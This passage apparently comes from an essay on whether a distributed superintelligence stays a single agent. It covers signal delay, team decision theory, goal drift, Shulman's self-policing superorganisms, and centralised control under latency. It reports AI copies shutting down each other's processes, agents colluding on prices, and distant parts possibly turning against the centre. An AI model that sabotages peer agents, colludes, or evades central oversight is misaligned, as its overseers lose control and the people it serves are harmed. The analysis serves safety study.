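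Entanglement would help a distributed AI modestly at best. It can help the parts coordinate choices that depend on inputs only one of them can see, but a part that needs a fact from another site still has to wait for it to arrive.

### When a message is worth the wait

The value of a message is the best expected payoff with it minus the best expected payoff without it. In the two-bit game, that is 0.25 of a win, or 0.146 if the parts share entangled particles. Whether a part should wait for the message depends on how much the payoff shrinks in the meantime.

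Suppose a win loses half its value in a time *h*, and the message takes a time *L*. If the parts win with probability *p* when they act at once, waiting is better when

2^(−*L*/*h*) > *p*, or *L* < *h* log₂(1/*p*)

Without entanglement, *p* is 0.75, so the parts should wait if the delay is less than about 0.42*h*. With entanglement, the limit drops to about 0.23*h*. Two sites 4,000 kilometres apart have a delay of 20 milliseconds, so they should wait if a win takes more than 48 milliseconds to lose half its value, or more than 88 milliseconds if they share entangled particles.

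A message is worth more when mistakes do damage. If a loss subtracts as much as a win adds, acting at once yields an average of 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5, so the parts should wait up to *h* for a message. With entanglement, the average rises to 0.71, and they should wait only up to *h*/2.

If the parts play repeatedly and have to finish each round before starting the next, waiting gives more wins per second only if *L* is less than *d*/3, where *d* is the time a round takes without waiting. If they can start new rounds while earlier messages are still on the way, they lose hardly any wins by waiting.

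In the two-bit game, A's input is still correct when B receives it. In other tasks, news goes out of date on the way. Moeller and Krishnamachari (2026), in *A Theory of Information Architecture for Networked Decisions*, give the example of two sensors that measure independent, changing quantities, each with mean zero and variance σ². A system wants to know their current average. With one current reading, the best estimate has a mean squared error of σ²/4. With both readings from a time τ ago, the error is

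(σ²/2)(1 − e^(−2τ/*T*))

where *T* is the coherence time, which measures how long an old reading stays useful for prediction. One fresh reading is therefore better than two old ones once these are more than about 0.35*T* old.

The same reasoning applies to teams whose cost depends on the squares of the parts' errors. Let η be the share of the loss from having no information that remains when each part uses only its own fresh reading. Moeller and Krishnamachari showed that fresh local information beats a complete but older picture when

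τ > (*T*/2) ln(1/(1 − η))

Suppose several sites share a power supply. Each benefits from drawing more when its own need is high, but a high total is bad for all of them. With two sites, and equal weight on each site's own penalty and the shared penalty, η is 0.25 and the threshold is 0.14*T*. With a hundred sites and ten times as much weight on the shared penalty, η is 0.91 and the threshold is 1.2*T*. At a delay of 20 milliseconds, the global picture is worth having only if conditions stay predictable for about 140 milliseconds in the first case, or about 17 milliseconds in the second.

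These thresholds assume that a part using the global picture ignores its own latest reading. In a real system, a part can combine the two and do at least as well as with either alone, or it can consult only its neighbours. On a ring of 64 sites, Moeller and Krishnamachari found that the best distance to look was one step when decisions depended mostly on nearby conditions, and five steps when they depended on conditions over a wider area.

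### When an action is also a message

Planning becomes harder when one part's action changes what another part sees. In 1968 the control theorist Hans Witsenhausen described a small example, which Lu and Li (2026), in *The Exact Boundary of Linear Optimality in Witsenhausen's Counterexample*, set out as follows:

1. Chance draws a number from a bell curve centred on zero, with standard deviation σ.
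2. Part A sees the number exactly and may shift it. The shift costs *k*² times its square.
3. Part B sees the shifted number through random noise with standard deviation 1, and subtracts its best estimate of it.
4. The team also pays the square of whatever is left.

In many problems with bell curves and squared costs, the best rules are linear, meaning that each part multiplies what it sees by a fixed number. With Witsenhausen's values of σ = 5 and *k* = 0.2, the best linear rules cost 0.96 on average. A cruder-looking rule, in which A moves every positive number to 5 and every negative number to −5, costs only 0.40. A's shifts cost a little, but they leave only two values, which B can easily tell apart despite the noise, so B removes almost all of the number.

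Other researchers have shown that the best linear rules can be worse than such signalling rules by an arbitrarily large factor. In October 2026, Lu and Li proved that linear rules are best exactly when *k* is at least a threshold, which is zero for σ up to ½ and rises towards 2 as σ grows. For σ = 5 the threshold is about 1.98, so the penalty for shifting would have to be about a hundred times that in Witsenhausen's example. Below the threshold, A's best rule is so irregular that no formula built from powers, roots, exponentials and logarithms can describe it exactly. Simple rules may still perform almost as well.

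So when the parts of a distributed AI communicate through their effects on the world, rules that look sensible may be far from the best. Better communication can remove this difficulty. Lu and Li cite a result by Ho and Chu that linear rules are best in problems of this type if each part knows everything that was known to the parts whose actions affected its observations. No effect travels faster than light, so a system could often meet this condition if its links ran at nearly light speed and carried enough data. A part would then receive the explanation for a change at about the time it saw the change.

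### How hard it is to plan for every case

A part that acts many times needs a plan that gives an action for every history of observations it might have. Suppose it has two possible actions and makes one of two observations after each action. A plan for five actions must cover 31 histories, so each part has 2³¹, or about two billion, possible plans. For ten actions, it has about 10³⁰⁸.

Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013) proved in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* that no method, however clever, can choose among these plans quickly in every case. They showed that planning over a fixed number of steps is NEXP-complete for two or more parts that share a payoff but see different things. This means the problem is at least as hard as any other in NEXP, the class of problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check in exponential time.

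Mathematicians have proved that some problems in NEXP have no polynomial-time solution, so this problem has none either. Bernstein and colleagues expected exact methods to need doubly exponential time in the worst case, although nobody has proved this. By comparison, a single agent that sees the whole state can find its best plan in polynomial time, and one with a partial view needs at most exponential time.

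The proof uses a puzzle about tiling a huge square floor so that neighbouring tiles match. Each part sees one randomly chosen position on the floor and names a tile for it without knowing the other part's position. The team loses a point if the two tiles could not belong to the same correct tiling. Because any pair of positions might come up, the parts can be sure of a perfect score only if they agreed on a correct tiling of the whole floor beforehand. A floor a million tiles wide takes only about 20 binary digits to describe, so a problem with a short description can require an enormous plan.

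The theorem is about the worst-case difficulty of finding rules, which a designer can do in advance. Guaranteeing a nearly optimal plan is also NEXP-hard, but typical problems can be much easier. In *Approximate Dec-POMDP Solving Using Multi-Agent A\**, Koops, Junges and Jansen (2024) searched for plans that depend only on each part's most recent observations. On a standard test in which two robots cooperate to push boxes, the search found plans for up to 100 steps that scored within 1% of an upper bound on the best possible score.

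Sinha and colleagues' method runs in polynomial time and comes close to the best known results on several standard tests, even though each part has little memory. Giving the parts more memory improved the results. The method guarantees only that no part can improve the result by changing only its own rule, so it may miss a better joint plan. *Scalable Solution Methods for Dec-POMDPs with Deterministic Dynamics* (2025) takes a similar approach to problems in which actions have predictable effects but each part may make thousands of different observations.

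These tests are tiny compared with the problem of running a civilisation-sized computer. But a system with fast links can avoid many hard cases if its parts regularly share their observations, because each plan then only has to cover the time until the next exchange.

### What a copy should choose

Identical copies have an advantage over other teams because each can predict the others by working out what it would do in their place. But doing the same thing is not always useful. *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2022) describes two self-driving taxis and two groups of passengers, one going home and one going to work. The team scores 2 if the taxis take different groups and 1 if both go to the same group. If the taxis follow the same rule and nothing distinguishes them, the best they can do is each toss a coin to choose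 a group, which gives an average score of 1.5. Neither taxi can raise that average by changing only its own behavior.

Numbering the taxis solves the problem. Both can then follow the same policy, "taxi 1 goes home and taxi 2 goes to work". A policy gives an action for each possible input, so identical programs can act differently when their inputs differ.

Decision theorists disagree about how an agent should reason when its copies face the same choice. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) compares three answers using a prisoner's dilemma between twins who reason in exactly the same way. Each twin gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, she gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing.

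- In causal decision theory, an agent considers only what her act will cause. She cannot affect her twin's choice, and defecting brings $1,000 more whatever the twin does, so she defects.
- In evidential decision theory, an agent also counts what her act would tell her about the world. If she cooperates, her twin almost certainly does too, so she cooperates.
- In functional decision theory, which Yudkowsky and Soares favour, an agent asks which output of her decision procedure would lead to the best outcome. Her twin uses the same procedure, so she cooperates.

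This dilemma arises because each twin wants money for herself. If both wanted the highest total, even a causal reasoner would cooperate, because cooperating would raise the total from $1,001,000 to $2,000,000 if the other twin cooperated, and from $2,000 to $1,001,000 if she defected. Copies of an AI face the dilemma if their goal refers to "my" results, but not if it refers to the results of the whole system.

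The theories can still disagree when the copies share a payoff. In Sinha and colleagues' game, a causal reasoner who expects her copy to choose *a* will also choose *a*, and the team gets 2. An evidential or functional reasoner assumes that her copy will choose whatever she chooses, so she compares 2 if both choose *a* with 6 if both choose *b*, and chooses *b*.

Defenders of causal theory reply that problems like the twins' dilemma reward irrational people. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, a critic of functional theory, says its defenders infer which choices are rational from which agents fare better. A system's designer can mostly avoid this dispute, because choosing a policy before the copies exist causes all of them to follow it. Even a causal reasoner would therefore install the best policy. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) likewise argues that AI and team agents should judge their actions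 by the payoff expected before the game starts.

### When copies know different things

A spread-out system can also count as one agent with a poor memory. As Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023) point out in *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games*, it may act at one site without information it had at another. In their analysis, a causal reasoner considers changing its action only at the present moment. An evidential reasoner considers changing its action in every situation it cannot tell apart from the present one, while its behaviour elsewhere stays fixed. Under the best policy, neither reasoner finds a change that would improve the result, but this can also be true of worse policies. Finding the best policy is NP-hard, even in some games only three moves deep.

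Reasoning about single acts goes wrong more easily once the copies receive different inputs. Suppose two copies get the numbers 1 and 2, and each earns $10 if one chooses A and the other chooses B. If copy 1 assumes that copy 2 will make the same choice, both options seem to earn nothing. If it assumes that copy 2 will make the opposite choice, both seem equally good, so it may pick A, and copy 2 may pick A by the same reasoning. They do better if each first compares whole policies, which assign a choice to each number. Two policies earn the money, "1 chooses A, 2 chooses B" and the reverse, and because the copies run identical programs, they will break the tie the same way and pick the same policy.

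Copies may also be unsure how many of them there are. *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* (2017) gives an example about a person who wakes once or twice and remembers nothing in between, and the same numbers apply to copies. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a system runs one copy or two. Choosing left earns 5 if there is one copy, and choosing right earns 2 for each copy if there are two. Before the toss, left is worth 2.5 on average and right is worth 2. But a copy might reason that it has a two-thirds chance of being one of a pair, and that its twin will choose as it does. It then values right at (2/3) × 4 = 2.67 and left at (1/3) × 5 = 1.67, and wrongly chooses right because it has counted the second copy twice, once in the probability and once in the payoff. A causal reasoner with the same probabilities would count only its own payoff, value right at (2/3) × 2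 = 1.33, and correctly choose left.

Comparing whole policies avoids both mistakes, but it works only if all the copies compare them in the same way. Two copies that have learned different things may calculate different best policies. If the copies in Sinha and colleagues' game had to estimate from their own data which option is worth 6, one might conclude that it is *a* and the other that it is *b*, each assuming that the other agrees. They would then choose differently, and the team would lose 10. Armstrong also found, in *anthropic decision theory tech report*, that an approach that works for identical agents fails for agents that differ, and proposed a more general theory. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they have no general method for working out which other decisions depend on the same procedure as one's own, so it is unclear how similar two copies must be for this reasoning to work.

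The common information approach in team theory is a practical remedy. The parts choose their policy using only the information they all have, and each then uses its private information only as an input to that policy. In the last example, both copies would choose using the data they had at their most recent exchange, even if one had since learned something better. They would sometimes both pick the worse option and get 2, but they would not lose 10. Each exchange updates the shared data, and every copy uses a timestamp to determine when to switch to the new policy, so occasional contact is enough to keep their plans compatible.

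## Whether the parts remain one agent

Rules chosen in advance keep distant copies working together only as long as the copies want the same thing. The argument from physics ends with the claim that their goals will diverge, because parts that act on different information eventually become separate agents with their own goals. But signal delay changes only what a part knows and when, so any change in what it wants must come from something else, such as learning or competition.

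The answer also depends on what counts as one agent. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, which can prevent any threat to its supremacy and control the main features of its territory. A world dictatorship, a democratic world republic or a sufficiently powerful AI would qualify. Bostrom (1998) had earlier remarked in an email discussion that a singleton "does not imply a unity of mind", since it could contain many independent minds.

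The minds within a singleton may have conflicting goals, like the citizens of a liberal democracy, while the top level enforces only a few background rules. Bostrom also allows for a singleton without a central ruler. If all advanced cultures came to hold the same values, or obeyed one moral code that they enforced on each other, together they would count as a single agency.

Control can be unified without thought being unified, and vice versa. A planet with one elected government has a single top authority but billions of minds. Two identical trading programs that bid against each other reason the same way but have no common authority.

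A superintelligence could keep its parts under one set of laws over much greater distances than it could think as a single mind. Signals would take several minutes to cross the inner solar system, which is too slow for a fast mind to follow one train of thought across it, but laws change slowly enough to hold over that distance. Under Bostrom's definition, several singletons could coexist only if they were too far apart to affect each other, so a government on Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies were within reach.

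Coherence is the degree to which the parts' actions fit one goal and one plan, and most cases fall between full coherence and none. Cutting every cable between two halves of a system would show whether each half can pursue a goal alone, but not whether their goals conflict. A better sign of conflict is one part hiding its plans from another, since parts that share a goal have no reason to do so.

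### Fast minds and slow mail

Thinking speed is the best physical reason to expect the parts to diverge. A mind that runs a million times faster than a human one experiences a year in 32 seconds of clock time. Light does not speed up with the mind, so it travels only 300 metres in each second the mind experiences.

Bandwidth shrinks by the same factor. A link that carries 10¹² bits per second delivers 10¹² ÷ 10⁶ = 10⁶ bits per subjective second, about as much as an early home broadband connection. The table below shows how bandwidth changes with thinking speed. The last column uses Hofman's estimate that a human brain holds about 10¹³ bits.

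| Speed compared with a human mind | Message through fibre to the far side of the Earth | Data per subjective second on a 10¹² bit/s link | Time to send a 10¹³-bit mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95 ms | 10¹² bits | 10 seconds |
| 1,000 | 95 seconds | 10⁹ bits | 2.8 hours |
| 1 million | 26 hours | 10⁶ bits | 116 days |
| 1 billion | 3 years | 1,000 bits | 317 years |

Such delays might make the parts of a superintelligence diverge, as human communities did. When news travelled by foot, horse and ship, new words and customs arose in each region faster than they could spread to others, so dialects became separate languages. English and Hindi descend from a common ancestor spoken some five or six thousand years ago. Minds running a million times faster than ours would experience the equivalent of five thousand years in less than two days.

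But at that speed the comparison is weaker than it looks. A message that takes 26 subjective hours to reach the other side of the world is far better than anything the Romans had, and empires in the age of sail held together despite delays of months. The delay across the Earth reaches a subjective month only at a speed-up of about 27 million, and a subjective year at about 330 million. Inside a building 100 metres wide, a mind running a million times faster than a human would wait a third of a subjective second for a message, which is no worse than the delay on a poor telephone line.

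Bandwidth may become a problem sooner. If a million of these fast minds at one site shared the 10¹² bit/s link, each would receive one bit per subjective second from the rest of the world, so they would learn nearly everything from one another. More cables would help, but if the system adds minds faster than it adds cables, the minds at each site will know much more about their own site than about any other.

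This might not change the parts' goals. A mind that spends a thousand subjective years checking a proof may have no reason to want anything different at the end. Languages split partly because nobody kept a master copy to compare them with, but an AI system could easily keep a master copy of its goals.

### How goals could drift

Learning is the most likely cause of drift. Today, copies of a language model usually run on the same fixed parameters and differ only in the text they are processing, so they cannot drift far. If a superintelligence kept learning as it worked, each part would change its parameters in response to its own experience.

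The economist Robin Hanson argues in *Shulman On Superorgs*, a reply to a paper by Carl Shulman, that the values of a large mind may not be separable from the rest of it. If so, parts that adapt to different local conditions may change their values along with their skills, and finding and removing the differences in values could take substantial resources.

As a toy calculation, suppose learning shifts a part's goals by one unit per subjective day, each time in a random direction. Random shifts partly cancel, so after *n* days the typical total is √*n* units. A part that the system corrects every day stays within about one unit of the others. A part that waits three years for a correction drifts about 33 units, or about 1,100 if local conditions always push it in the same direction. Delay limits how often the system can correct a distant part, but it does not cause the drift.

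Accidental copying errors matter much less. If one bit in 10¹⁵ flips during copying, a 10¹³-bit mind arrives with an error about once in a hundred copies. The receiving site can detect the error with a checksum, a short number calculated from the whole file, and request another copy. A 256-bit checksum would miss a random error about once in 10⁷⁷ cases. Goals are more likely to change when a part builds a successor with a different design, because the part cannot copy its old parameters into the new design and has to train the goals in again.

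Competition among the parts can spread a change that began by accident. Suppose one part in ten thousand starts to value its own growth, and these parts multiply 1% faster per generation than the others. After a thousand generations, their ratio to the others has grown by a factor of 1.01¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 21,000, and they make up about two-thirds of the population. This can happen even on a single chip, as long as parts influence how often the system copies them and their goals affect how they use that influence.

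Training the group as a whole may not realign the agents' goals. When many separately trained agents share one score, it is hard to tell how much each one raised or lowered it. An agent that starts to learn a useful skill may at first get in the others' way. This lowers the group's score, so the agent learns to stop trying.

A group whose members have different goals may be less effective at pursuing any one aim than a single system of equal ability, so different goals do not always make a group more dangerous. But competition can lead a group to behave in harmful ways that no member would have chosen alone.

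### What could hold the parts together

Digital minds can use methods of staying united that no human organisation has. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, describes them for emulations, which are software models of individual human brains. A superorganism, in this sense, is a group of related emulations whose members are willing to sacrifice themselves for shared aims. It could prevent drift as follows:

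1. The group saves the state of one emulation and tests copies of it thoroughly, by staging situations and by inspecting the software directly, until it is confident of their loyalties.
2. It makes as many copies of the saved state as it needs, and each copy works for a short time.
3. It deletes each copy before its values can change much, and replaces it with a fresh one.

Billions of copies of one saved emulation could staff an army, a civil service and a police force, all with the same values. Shulman expected competition to favour such groups. A group could save an emulation at its most alert and use a rested copy for every short task, which might make the group several times more productive.

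Distance does little harm to this method. At a million times human speed, an eight-hour shift lasts 29 milliseconds, less than a third of the time a message takes to reach the far side of the Earth. A distant centre therefore could not supervise each shift, but it would not need to, because the site needs only a local copy of the saved state and something reliable to carry out the replacements. Short-lived copies can do that job too.

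The main drawback is that copies forget what they have learned. Shulman proposes saving a new state after a copy has learned what a job requires, but that state may also contain new values, so the testing has to be repeated. Hanson adds that copies adapted to different tasks may be hard to merge into one mind with all their skills. The copy that is best on average may be much worse at each job than a specialist.

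Neural networks may be easier to merge than brains. Google's DiLoCo experiments repeatedly combined what eight sites had learned into one model with almost no loss of quality. But the sites all trained for the same objective and exchanged results throughout the run, so the experiments do not show that minds could merge after subjective centuries in different jobs.

A system could also let its parts specialise and police them, as the human body does. Liver cells and nerve cells differ far more than two random bacteria of one species do, but they have lost the ability to live and reproduce on their own, and the body destroys many of the cells that start to multiply out of turn. Cancer develops when this control fails. A large AI could likewise control its parts' resources, copying and learning while letting them do their jobs in different ways, so that it would contain an enormous variety of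 minds and still be one agent at the top level.

This kind of policing depends on contact. Light takes hours to reach the outer planets, and for a part that runs a million times faster than a human, each hour is 114 subjective years, far longer than the delays that sailing empires survived. Across a galaxy, tens of thousands of years of ordinary time may pass before the centre responds to a problem. Because the universe is expanding, parts that travel far enough away will eventually be unable to exchange signals.

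At such distances, unity depends on the goals that the parts and any local police took with them. An agent usually has a reason to keep its goals fixed, since a future version with different goals would do less to achieve the current ones. If all the parts keep their goals, they can learn, believe and do different things for billions of years and remain a team. Nobody knows how to build goals that would last that long. Shulman thought that emulations would probably try to form a singleton before they spread into space, because forming one afterwards might be infeasible.

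Even perfectly copied goals can conflict if they contain words such as "here" or "my". Two sites with the identical goal "keep this site supplied with power" will compete for the same power station. The goal "keep every site supplied" means the same thing wherever the system copies it.

Hanson thinks that shared values matter less than Shulman supposed. In nature and in human society, shared values are strong within one brain or a small team and much weaker across a species or a nation, even though larger groups would gain much from coordination. Parts that want the same thing can also coordinate badly, as the team problems with a common payoff show. Hanson expects copies of one intensely trained emulation to cooperate a little better because they share values, but sees no reason for this to extend to a whole civilisation. Property rights, contracts and trade can provide most of the same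 gains without shared goals. An emulation could even agree, before it is created, that its life will end when it can no longer pay for its computing.

Hanson's historical pattern is good evidence about creatures that cannot copy their minds or inspect each other's, but weaker evidence about software that can do both. This difference doesn't weaken the point about contracts, which suggests that parts with different goals might still behave much like one system.

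### Bargains between parts

Fighting wastes resources, so parts whose goals have come apart usually have something to gain from a deal. Suppose two parts, A and B, control 100 units of energy between them. If they fight, they destroy 40 units and keep 30 each. A standard rule in game theory, the Nash bargaining solution, chooses the division that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over fighting. If A gets *x*, that product is

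(*x* − 30) × (70 − *x*)

The product is largest when *x* is 50, so they split the energy equally. If a fight would instead leave A with 50 and B with 20, the product becomes (*x* − 50)(80 − *x*), and A gets 65 and B 35. B gets less than before because a fight would leave it with less than A, but each side still gets 15 units more than it would by fighting.

The two parts can also merge their goals. Suppose A wants mathematical results and B wants biological ones. The computer at site 1 can produce 10 units of mathematics or 2 of biology, and the one at site 2 can produce 2 of mathematics or 10 of biology. If A controls site 2 and B controls site 1, each gets only 2 units of what it wants. A joint system that gave both goals equal weight would produce 10 units of each. The two would then be a single agent again, with a compound goal.

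Merging can work even if A and B disagree about the future. Each can accept less weight in outcomes it considers unlikely in return for more weight in outcomes it expects.

Deals like these need trust, which programs can sometimes establish by reading each other. Suppose each twin in the prisoner's dilemma leaves the choice to a program that can first read the other twin's program. Both submit the same one: "If the other program's text is identical to mine, cooperate; otherwise, defect." Both programs cooperate, and each twin gets $1,000,000. If one twin submits any other program, the texts differ, so the other twin's program defects and the twin who deviated gets at most $1,000.

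Neither twin can gain by changing her program, even if she cares only about herself. Game theorists call this a program equilibrium. Requiring identical text is fragile, since one extra space would end the cooperation. A more flexible program searches for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate, and cooperates if it finds one. A theorem by the logician Martin Löb implies that two such programs will both find a proof if they can search for long enough.

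Two difficulties limit how much this would help a distributed AI. First, nobody can prove much about what a large neural network will do, so the contracts would probably have to govern simpler programs that control money, power or weapons. Second, a program's text is already old when it arrives. At a million times human speed, a part on the far side of the Earth has 26 subjective hours to replace the program it sent before the text arrives.

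So something at the distant site has to prevent or report changes. In the treaties Shulman proposed between superorganisms, joint inspection teams made up of copies from every side would do this. The inspectors would run inside an open-source program that protects them from tampering, and any one of them could raise the alarm. All their messages would be short and public, which would make it hard to hide a code in them. Regular resets to a saved state would stop the inspectors from carrying military secrets home. Shulman thought that enough of these agreements could combine many superorganisms into a global singleton.

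Bargaining can still fail when the parts misjudge how a fight would turn out, and delay makes this more likely because each part knows only how strong the others used to be. Greater unity inside each part could also make war between the parts more tempting. In Shulman's example, a surprise attack would completely destroy the enemy, but retaliation would kill 90% of the attacker's population. A society of individuals who each want to survive would regard that as a disaster, but a superorganism could treat it as a temporary loss and replace the dead with new copies.

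### Evidence from current models

Experiments on today's AI models show how coherence can fail, although none was a test of distance. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether models fail by consistently aiming at the wrong thing or by behaving inconsistently. They put the same questions to each model at least 30 times and divided its errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

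Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how widely its answers scatter around that average. "Error incoherence" is variance as a share of total error, which is bias² plus variance. For example, if bias² is 0.01 and variance is 0.03, error incoherence is 75%.

This share rose on science questions, programming tasks and safety tests as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. When Hägele and colleagues compared attempts at the same question, the longer attempts were more incoherent but about equally accurate. Larger models were more consistent than smaller ones on easy questions, but on the hardest questions they were about as inconsistent or slightly more so. Averaging several answers reduced the variance in proportion to their number. In the example, averaging ten answers would cut error incoherence from 75% to 23%.

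Critics objected mainly to the word "incoherence". In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, RobertM pointed out that a model that rarely errs can still have a high incoherence score if its few errors are random, while a rock is perfectly coherent because it always does the same thing. So a superintelligence with a high score might still pursue a harmful goal very effectively. A reply defending the paper accepted some of the criticism and suggested the more precise term "cross-sample error-consistency". *Another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that the effect of long reasoning may come from the questions rather than the models, because a long argument can make more of the possible answers look plausible than a short one.

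Hägele and colleagues ran one model repeatedly, with no messages between the runs, so their results bear at most indirectly on the effects of communication delay. If copies that work alone for a long time make more random errors, they need to compare results, and distance makes that slower. Random errors make the copies less reliable but do not turn them into rivals, and if the average copy still aims at the original goal, the group still has a shared purpose.

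Experiments with groups of agents provide more relevant evidence, and in these the agents' instructions caused the conflict. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which three copies of the same Claude model shared one computer, each with instructions to translate the same program into a different language. At first, none knew about the others. Machine's *Anthropic agents launch "turf wars" and get locked into "conflict loops"* (2026) reports that the copies concluded their rivals were interfering on purpose and began to shut down each other's processes. Faster links between the copies would not have resolved the conflict, because the program could not end up in three languages at once.

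More capable copies were not necessarily more peaceful. *你的AI可能“抱团”骗你？* (冷眸, 2026), a Chinese account of the same study, reports that more capable agents could lock accounts and stop processes before they had worked out what was causing the conflict. The study also found that agents that were supposed to compete on price colluded without being asked to, using public signals rather than direct messages.

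Sharing a goal did not guarantee good decisions either. When the researchers divided the relevant facts among the members of a group, the best groups chose correctly about 85% of the time, less often than a single agent that had all the facts.

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues, 2026) simulated everyday tasks in which several users shared a resource. In all four settings, results were worse when each user had a separate agent than when one agent served everybody. Some agents overrode other users' requests or made unsupported claims about them. A team leader and clear priorities helped when the agents shared a budget. For failed group food orders, a simpler remedy was to stop agents from ordering until they had read their messages. Those messages had already arrived, so the delay was in the agents' reading and not in the network.

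A far larger group did well with a single goal. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes how 1,000 copies of one model repeated the computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours. Each copy had its own virtual machine, and they shared their work through a code repository and an ordinary database. One copy led and the other 999 helped. They had a list of 60 statements to prove and 47 lemmas from the earlier project, but no researcher directed them. They used a third as many tokens as the original team.

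Three copies with incompatible instructions fought, while a thousand with a common task, a formal proof, worked together. A formal proof is an unusually easy task to share, and the thousand copies had little to compete for. Even so, the contrast suggests that the agents' instructions matter more than their number or whether they run on separate machines.

Neither experiment could show whether the copies' goals drift apart over long separations, because each lasted only hours and did not retrain the copies as they worked. A direct test would let copies keep learning in different surroundings, vary how often they exchange updates, and measure their goals separately from their skills. DiLoCo would be a convenient starting point because its users can choose how long the sites train before synchronising.

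## Steering and stopping a system spread over space

Even if every part of the system has the same goal, equipment at a distant site can fail, software faults can spread, and the part in charge can make mistakes. If only the centre can correct these problems, they keep growing while a report travels in and a correction travels back. The delay can also lead to overcorrection, as when someone keeps turning up a slow hot tap in a cold shower and the water ends up too hot.

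### How late a correction can be

Control engineers study this with a simple model. Let *y* be the distance of some quantity from its target, such as the load on a power supply. Left alone, *y* grows at a rate ρ, so it doubles every 0.69/ρ seconds. The centre pushes back with strength *k*, but it responds to the value of *y* from a time τ ago:

rate of change of *y* = ρ*y*(now) − *ky*(τ ago)

Without a delay, any *k* greater than ρ brings *y* back to its target. *Stabilization of nonautonomous linear parabolic equations with inputs subject to time-delay* (2025) proves that no value of *k* works once the delay τ reaches 1/ρ. Weak corrections are too small to offset the growth, and strong ones overshoot because the centre keeps correcting an error after it has gone. The longest tolerable delay is 0.94/ρ if *k* is 10% greater than ρ, but 0.15/ρ if *k* is ten times ρ.

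So the centre can suppress only disturbances that grow more slowly than 1/τ. More elaborate controllers do not raise this limit much. According to *Lecture 7 FRTN10 Multivariable Control* (Automatic Control LTH, Lund University, 2019), a linear controller should respond faster than the disturbance grows but more slowly than about 1.6/τ, which is possible only if the growth rate is below 1.6/τ. A bicycle falling sideways has a growth rate of about 2.6 per second, so by this rule a rider needs to react within about 0.6 seconds.

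The table applies the simple model to three systems. The delay includes the journey to the centre and back, but no time for thinking.

| System | Distance to the centre | Delay τ | Doubling time must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building, fibre links | 100 m | 0.95 µs | 0.7 µs |
| Planet, fibre links | 20,000 km | 190 ms | 0.13 s |
| Swarm in the Earth's orbit around the Sun | 660 light-seconds | 22 minutes | 15 minutes |

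If a software fault doubles the number of affected computers every ten seconds, a centre on the same planet receives a report and responds before the number has grown by 2%. In the solar swarm, the number would have time to double 132 times before the centre responded, which is enough to affect every computer there.

The limit applies only to disturbances that amplify themselves. If a part's goals drift by random steps, a delay lets the error grow, but a late correction can still remove it. Even self-amplifying disturbances can grow slowly. If some parts multiply 1% faster per generation than their neighbours, the centre has about a hundred generations to respond.

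A centre can overcome the limit by predicting what *y* will be when its correction arrives and correcting for that value instead of the old one. The same 2025 paper shows that this can work for any known delay, provided the centre has a good model and keeps updating its forecast. However, errors grow during the delay just as the disturbance does. If a disturbance doubles ten times before the correction arrives, a measurement error of 0.1% becomes about as large as the original disturbance. The centre also cannot predict a fault that starts after the site sent the latest data the centre has received.

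### How much the link must carry

A fast link can still be too narrow. By the data-rate theorem, as Khojasteh, Tallapragada and colleagues (2016) state it in *The value of timing information in event-triggered control*, the controller of a quantity with growth rate ρ must receive at least

ρ/ln 2 bits per second

This means the centre needs at least one bit for each doubling. Between messages, its uncertainty about the quantity doubles in the time the quantity would take to double, and one bit can at most halve that uncertainty. If the centre receives fewer bits, its uncertainty grows without limit and its corrections become guesses. Halving the error every ten seconds takes an extra tenth of a bit per second beyond the rate that keeps it from growing.

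Controlling one disturbance that doubles every ten seconds takes only 0.1 bits per second, but the requirements add up when disturbances are independent. Reports from a site with a billion parts, each with a thousand independent quantities that could double every second, would fill a link of 10¹² bits per second. A centre on the same planet would be close enough to correct any one disturbance, but it could not keep track of them all.

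Silence can carry some of this information. If a part is set to report as soon as its error passes a certain size, the centre can infer from each second without a report that the error is still below that size. Khojasteh and colleagues found that such a scheme can work with very few transmitted bits if the delay is short enough. The advantage shrinks as the delay grows. Once the delay exceeds one doubling time, the sensor has to send more than the theorem's minimum because its reports are out of date when they arrive.

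### Delegating or slowing down

A designer whose centre is too far away can slow the parts down or give them authority to correct problems themselves.

Slowing the computers also slows the growth of disturbances inside them. For a single centre to control the ten-second fault across the solar swarm, the computers would have to run at least 92 times more slowly, and more slowly still for a safe margin. The swarm would then do about 1% of the work it could do at full speed. Slowing the computers would also not slow outside events, such as a solar flare or a rival's actions.

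If control is delegated, a controller in the same building can respond within a microsecond and send the centre only a summary. The centre then supervises the controllers instead of the computers, which works if the controllers themselves go wrong slowly enough. For example, a centre 22 minutes away could never manage a ten-second fault, but a local controller can stop it. If that controller's own behaviour becomes harmful over ten years, the centre can easily correct it.

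However, the local controller can do damage before anybody stops it. A controller in charge of a gigawatt could waste about 370 megawatt-hours in the 22 minutes before a correction arrived. Budgets set in advance limit the harm, and the centre can make slow decisions itself, such as where to build new sites.

Some people argue that any such limits put a unified system at a disadvantage. A distant part that must follow strict rules will handle surprises less well than a free one, just as a military unit that may act on its own judgement often outfights one that waits for orders. But a part free enough to be effective may use its freedom against the centre. On this view, a system spread over space cannot avoid this problem, which employers also have with their employees.

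One reply is that much of the trouble between people comes from their separate interests, which evolution gave them and a designer need not build into a machine. Regular resets to a saved state could also keep a part loyal, but they would erase what it had learned, so anyone who relies on them concedes much of the point about effectiveness.

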